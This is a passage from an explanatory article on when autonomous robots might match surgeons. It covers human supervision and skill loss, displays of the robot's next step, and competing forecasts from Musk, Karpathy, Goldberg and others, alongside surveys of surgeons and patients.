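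Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allow. For surgeons, regular manual practice would mean doing some operations that the robot could do, which would put some patients at greater risk if the robot is safer at those operations.

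In the invented example with 9,000 ordinary patients, the robot injures 0.1% and surgeons injure 0.2%. Reserving a fifth of those patients for surgeons to practice on would cause about two extra injuries. Surgeons would also injure 12 of the 1,000 difficult patients. The practice would prevent at least as many injuries as it caused if surgeons without it would injure 14 or more of the difficult patients. Nobody has measured whether they would. Hospitals could use simulators for some of the practice, but it isn't clear how well these would preserve surgeons' ability to read inflamed anatomy.

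Assigning one supervising surgeon to each patient prevents queues like the one that stranded Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. If a surgeon oversaw three operations at once and each had a 5% chance of needing help, two or more would need it in about 0.7% of sessions, or more often if the problems had a shared cause. With one surgeon per patient, somebody is always there but may not be paying attention. The hospital also loses much of the staff saving that would make it want the robot.

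**Remote specialists.** In 2001, Jacques Marescaux and colleagues in New York operated remotely to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. They controlled the instruments from the start, with a team beside the patient, so the operation didn't test whether a distant surgeon could take over suddenly. A specialist on a video link could help identify a confusing duct while the robot is paused, but would have the same 12 seconds to respond to the bleed, even with a perfect connection.

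**Showing the robot's next step.** If surgeons can see what the robot is about to do, they can stop a mistake before it happens. Cho and colleagues describe several related experiments. Vörös and colleagues used augmented reality to overlay a robot's planned screw positions in the spine on the surgeon's view, and let the surgeon adjust the plan. Chen and colleagues combined such a display with force feedback and tracking of the surgeon's attention, and the surgeon and robot together drilled better than either alone. An earlier version of STAR, the bowel-suturing robot, varied how much it did by itself according to its confidence, which reduced the operator's working time.

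These experiments tested shared control, in which the surgeon stays involved throughout, so they don't show whether a display would help someone who has been watching passively. Cho and colleagues also caution that people behave differently when the stakes feel real, so laboratory results may not hold in an operating theatre.

SRT-H already produces its instructions in words, so a screen could easily show that the robot is about to clip the cystic duct. But if the robot had mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct, the words would still look correct. The screen would have to mark the tube the robot is aiming at, early enough for the surgeon to compare it with the anatomy and object if it is wrong.

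## What experts and patients expect

Nobody has tested an autonomous robot on the full range of gallbladder operations, so any date for when one will match surgeons is partly a guess. Engineers and surgeons know things that haven't been published, so their guesses are worth hearing, but many of them have a stake in the answer. Elon Musk's Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, and some robotics professors have founded companies. Some surgeons may not want a machine to replace them, while others may gain from more robots. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) cites a study that linked higher industry payments to surgeons with more use of surgical robots.

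People also mean different things by robot surgery. Jacobs, a professor of surgery, writes that a robot has removed a gallbladder autonomously and that robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4 autonomy. He is probably referring to SRT-H, which did only the clipping and cutting, on tissue from dead pigs. Lee and colleagues found no level 4 robots among those the FDA had cleared. If experts disagree about what robots have already done, their forecasts for 2030 are hard to compare.

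### Better than the best surgeons in three years

In an interview published in January 2026, the podcast host Peter Diamandis asked Elon Musk when Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would outperform the best surgeons. According to a transcript in The Singju Post, Musk answered "Three years" and later allowed four, to leave some margin. He added that Optimus robots that are great surgeons would probably outnumber all the surgeons on Earth.

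Musk argues that good surgeons are scarce, take very long to train and make mistakes, while robots improve through "three exponentials multiplied by each other": AI software, AI chips and the dexterity of the hardware. He expects Optimus robots to eventually build more of themselves, which would speed up this improvement further. He also points to laser eye surgery, where nobody would want even the steadiest surgeon to hold the laser by hand.

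If each of the three doubled every year, their product would grow eightfold a year and 512-fold in three years. If that meant 512 times fewer failures, a robot that now fails in half of its operations would fail in 0.1% of them by Musk's deadline. But he gave no figure for how often Optimus fails at any surgical task, and no evidence that failures decrease as fast as computing power grows. A faster chip doesn't reveal a duct hidden under fat. Laser eye surgery is also unusually easy to automate because the surgeon plans it beforehand.

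Diamandis may have a better argument. Robots can share their memories, so he expects that every Optimus surgeon will have seen "every possible perturbation". A surgeon who removes 2,000 gallbladders in a career will meet about 20 patients with a stray duct from the right side of the liver. Robots that together did 500,000 of these operations a year would meet about 5,000 such patients a year. This would be a real advantage, but only once robots were operating on that scale, and even then some patients would have problems that no robot had seen.

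Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called Musk's claim "not credible" in The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*. He thinks patients vary too much "to permit accurate programming", and that it would take years to compare outcomes. His first objection applies better to older robots than to learned policies, which nobody programs case by case. The second is harder to answer. Suppose the best surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.1% of operations and Optimus does so in 0.05%. A trial of this one kind of surgery would need about 47,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Caplan also said that robots still can't drive taxis safely through city streets, which Waymo's record contradicts.

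### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, expects slower progress where failures have serious consequences. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described improving reliability as a "march of nines". Succeeding 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. He therefore learns little from an impressive demonstration about when a product will be ready.

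His rule is easy to write as a formula. If a robot's failure rate is f₀ today and each nine takes c years, the rate after t years is

f = f₀ × 10^(−t/c)

Tesla's pace of two or three nines in five years means that c, the time needed to cut the failure rate tenfold (one nine), is between 1.7 and 2.5 years. The specification for clipping and cutting allows serious duct injuries in 0.05% of operations. Reducing the failure rate from 10% to that level takes 2.3 nines, or about four to six years at Tesla's pace.

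That is less gloomy than the argument sounds, but probably too optimistic for surgery. Nobody has shown that a robot can complete even 90% of whole gallbladder operations, so surgical robots may not have reached the first nine. Tesla could also learn from cars that its customers were driving anyway. And Karpathy's rule is based on his experience rather than measurements. If the remaining failures come from many different, very rare situations, each nine could take longer than the one before.

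Karpathy and Musk both describe exponential improvement. In the example of three doublings, failures fall eightfold each year, which adds 0.9 nines of reliability annually, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 at Tesla under Karpathy. They disagree mainly about how fast robots are improving and how far along they already are.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that people rely heavily on touch when they use their hands, and that robots can't learn to use touch from videos, which don't record it. If he's right, the problem would extend to surgery, since surgeons judge partly by feel how firmly scar tissue is holding. However, surgeons who control robots have long worked with little or no sense of touch, so an autonomous robot may manage without it too.

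### The 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg thinks robots have far too little of the data that learned policies need. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large AI models. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text averaging three-quarters of a word), a person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 89,000 years to read them all.

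To train a robot in the same way, developers need video paired with records of the robot's movements. Goldberg estimates that the largest such dataset contains about one year of data. People usually collect this data by steering a robot through a task repeatedly, so eight hours of work produces eight hours of data. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years to arrive.

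Goldberg doesn't mean this as a forecast, and the comparison is loose because a year of video paired with movements may teach a robot more, or less, than a year of reading teaches a chatbot. Most robot policies also start from models already trained on text and images, so they may need less robot data. More robots would also collect data faster. Ten thousand robots working eight hours a day would record 100,000 years of data in 30 years, and a million would do it in about four months. The harder problem, which Goldberg raises, is finding buyers for a million robots before they work well.

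Goldberg doubts that developers can close the gap with simulation or internet videos. Simulated data works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but it's unreliable for handling objects, because tiny errors in friction or shape can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from it.

He would instead use what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Developers build a robot by combining learned software with modules based on geometry and physics, which they can test and fix separately. The robot then works well enough to sell, collects data while it works, and improves. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines have sorted over 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data in four years.

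Those figures work out to about 520 packages an hour for each machine, and Goldberg says the machines drop a package a few times an hour. If "a few" means three, they drop about 0.6% of packages. Ambi can keep collecting data at that failure rate because somebody can pick up a dropped package, but a hospital couldn't let a surgical robot injure 0.6% of its patients while it learned.

At a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six researchers debated whether data will solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics*, presents their arguments. Daniela Rus argued for data. She said that physics provides clean models for controlled settings, "but the moment we step outside, those assumptions collapse", according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. She sees rare situations as a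 reason to want more data, because a programmer won't think of them but a large enough set of recordings will include them.

Russ Tedrake, who also develops general-purpose robot policies at the Toyota Research Institute, said that "once you scale the data, surprising robustness emerges." He described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

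Data is also getting cheaper to collect. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post by a roboticist who used to favour separately engineered modules, reports that a mobile robot kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, once the price of a single arm. The post concludes that data will "eventually" solve robotics.

Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued in the debate for keeping mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg wanted to combine models with data, and described robots trained only on raw data that struggled with edge cases a physics-based model could have predicted. Tedrake himself said that robots will probably need both, and that solving robotics "may take decades".

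Goldberg also accepts that learning from data will eventually prove the better approach, so the dispute is mostly about what to do until then. He said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that he doesn't expect humanoid robots to outperform surgeons in two years, five years "or even 10 years". The stress tests of robot policies partly support both sides, since broader training helped when conditions changed but performance still dropped substantially.

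Surgery has a source of data that household robots lack, which is recordings of robot-assisted operations. Surgeons did over 2.68 million of these operations in 2024, according to Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy* (2026). If each took two hours and hospitals had kept the video and the instruments' movements, that year would have produced about 600 years of data without extra risk to patients. But hospitals would have to share the recordings and protect patients' privacy, and the recordings still wouldn't cover a robot's own mistakes.

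### One task at a time

Many surgeons expect robots to take over parts of an operation while a surgeon stays in charge. In *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics (2026)*, a team of surgeons and engineers, mostly in London, predicts that surgeons will remain "procedural leaders" who supervise, coordinate and make the high-level decisions. The team expects robots to drape patients, hand over instruments, fetch supplies and carry out some surgical actions under human control. It says AI has had little effect on surgery so far because developers have typically trained their models on only dozens of cases.

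Khanna and colleagues also write that robots won't replace surgeons "for the foreseeable future", although they call autonomous surgery "the future". Both teams include researchers from King's College London, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the teams were unconnected.

Krieger's group also started SRT-H with one phase of one operation, but it hopes to extend the robot to other kinds of surgery and eventually to a complete operation. Krieger may therefore see working task by task as only a stage.

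Jacobs is more concerned with the conditions for using autonomous robots than with when they will arrive. Before they spread, he wants standards like those in aviation and clear answers about who is accountable when a robot harms someone. The American College of Surgeons published his article but notes that the opinions are his own.

This gradual view fits the machines already in use, which do narrow tasks that people set up for them. It is also hard to disprove, because the London team gives no dates and "the foreseeable future" could mean five years or fifty. Musk's forecast is much less plausible, but anyone can check it in 2029.

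### What surveys have found

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents' median forecast was that AI would outperform human surgeons by 2053. They knew about AI but not necessarily about surgery, and they answered before anyone had built policies like SRT-H's.

Surgeons seem to welcome AI in general. Future Medicine cites an international survey of surgeons by Arboit, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in which 80% believed AI would have a positive effect on surgery, 97% were willing to use it in their practice, and 53% had significant ethical concerns. But the survey asked about AI in surgery as a whole, so a surgeon who would use software to write up an operation but refuse to let a robot cut could still have answered favorably.

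Patients are more hesitant. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults whether they would want AI-based robots used in their own surgery, and 59% said they wouldn't. Khanna and colleagues also cite research in which patients were reluctant to trust AI with diagnosis, and suggest these doubts may extend to robotic surgery.

People may become more willing to be treated by a machine once they have tried one. Only 18% of patients whose blood Aletta drew said they would rather have a person next time. But they had all agreed to try it, and a failed blood draw is much less serious than a cut bile duct. Surveys also rarely include failure rates for the robot and the surgeon, and including them might change many answers. Diamandis predicts that younger people will come to refuse surgery by a human, but he cited no survey.

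Jacobs writes that when he had major surgery himself, he valued his surgeon's explanations beforehand and visits afterwards as well as technical skill. A patient like him might accept a robot for the clipping if a surgeon still explained the operation and took responsibility for it. Asking people only whether they would want a robot to operate on them can't reveal this.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

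In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took Karpathy on a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought self-driving "was very close". Waymo didn't begin carrying the public without anyone at the wheel until 2020, and its cars were still passing stopped school buses in 2026. Karpathy's forecast had no date, but he now thinks he was too optimistic.

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists by 2021, according to Future Medicine. Britain's radiology workforce has grown by about 5% a year over the past five years, and Hinton has acknowledged that his timing was wrong. That growth doesn't show whether AI can read a scan better than radiologists can. Similarly, a robot could become better than surgeons at clipping ducts without reducing the number of surgeons.

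Musk's dates for Optimus have slipped. The Independent reports that in 2022 he suggested the first production models could be ready the following year, and that in 2024 he gave 2026 as the date for selling them. Tesla has also missed ambitious production targets, according to Fortune (2026). But at the robot's debut in October 2022, Musk said people could probably buy one "within three to five years" (Fortune, 2022), which gives him until October 2027.

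Experts have sometimes been too cautious. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots could do so by 2023. One explanation for the difference is Goldberg's data gap, as developers had vast amounts of text to train on but very few recordings of robots at work. There are so few forecasts to score, and people tend to remember the most embarrassing ones, so nobody can calculate how far to discount the next prediction about surgery.
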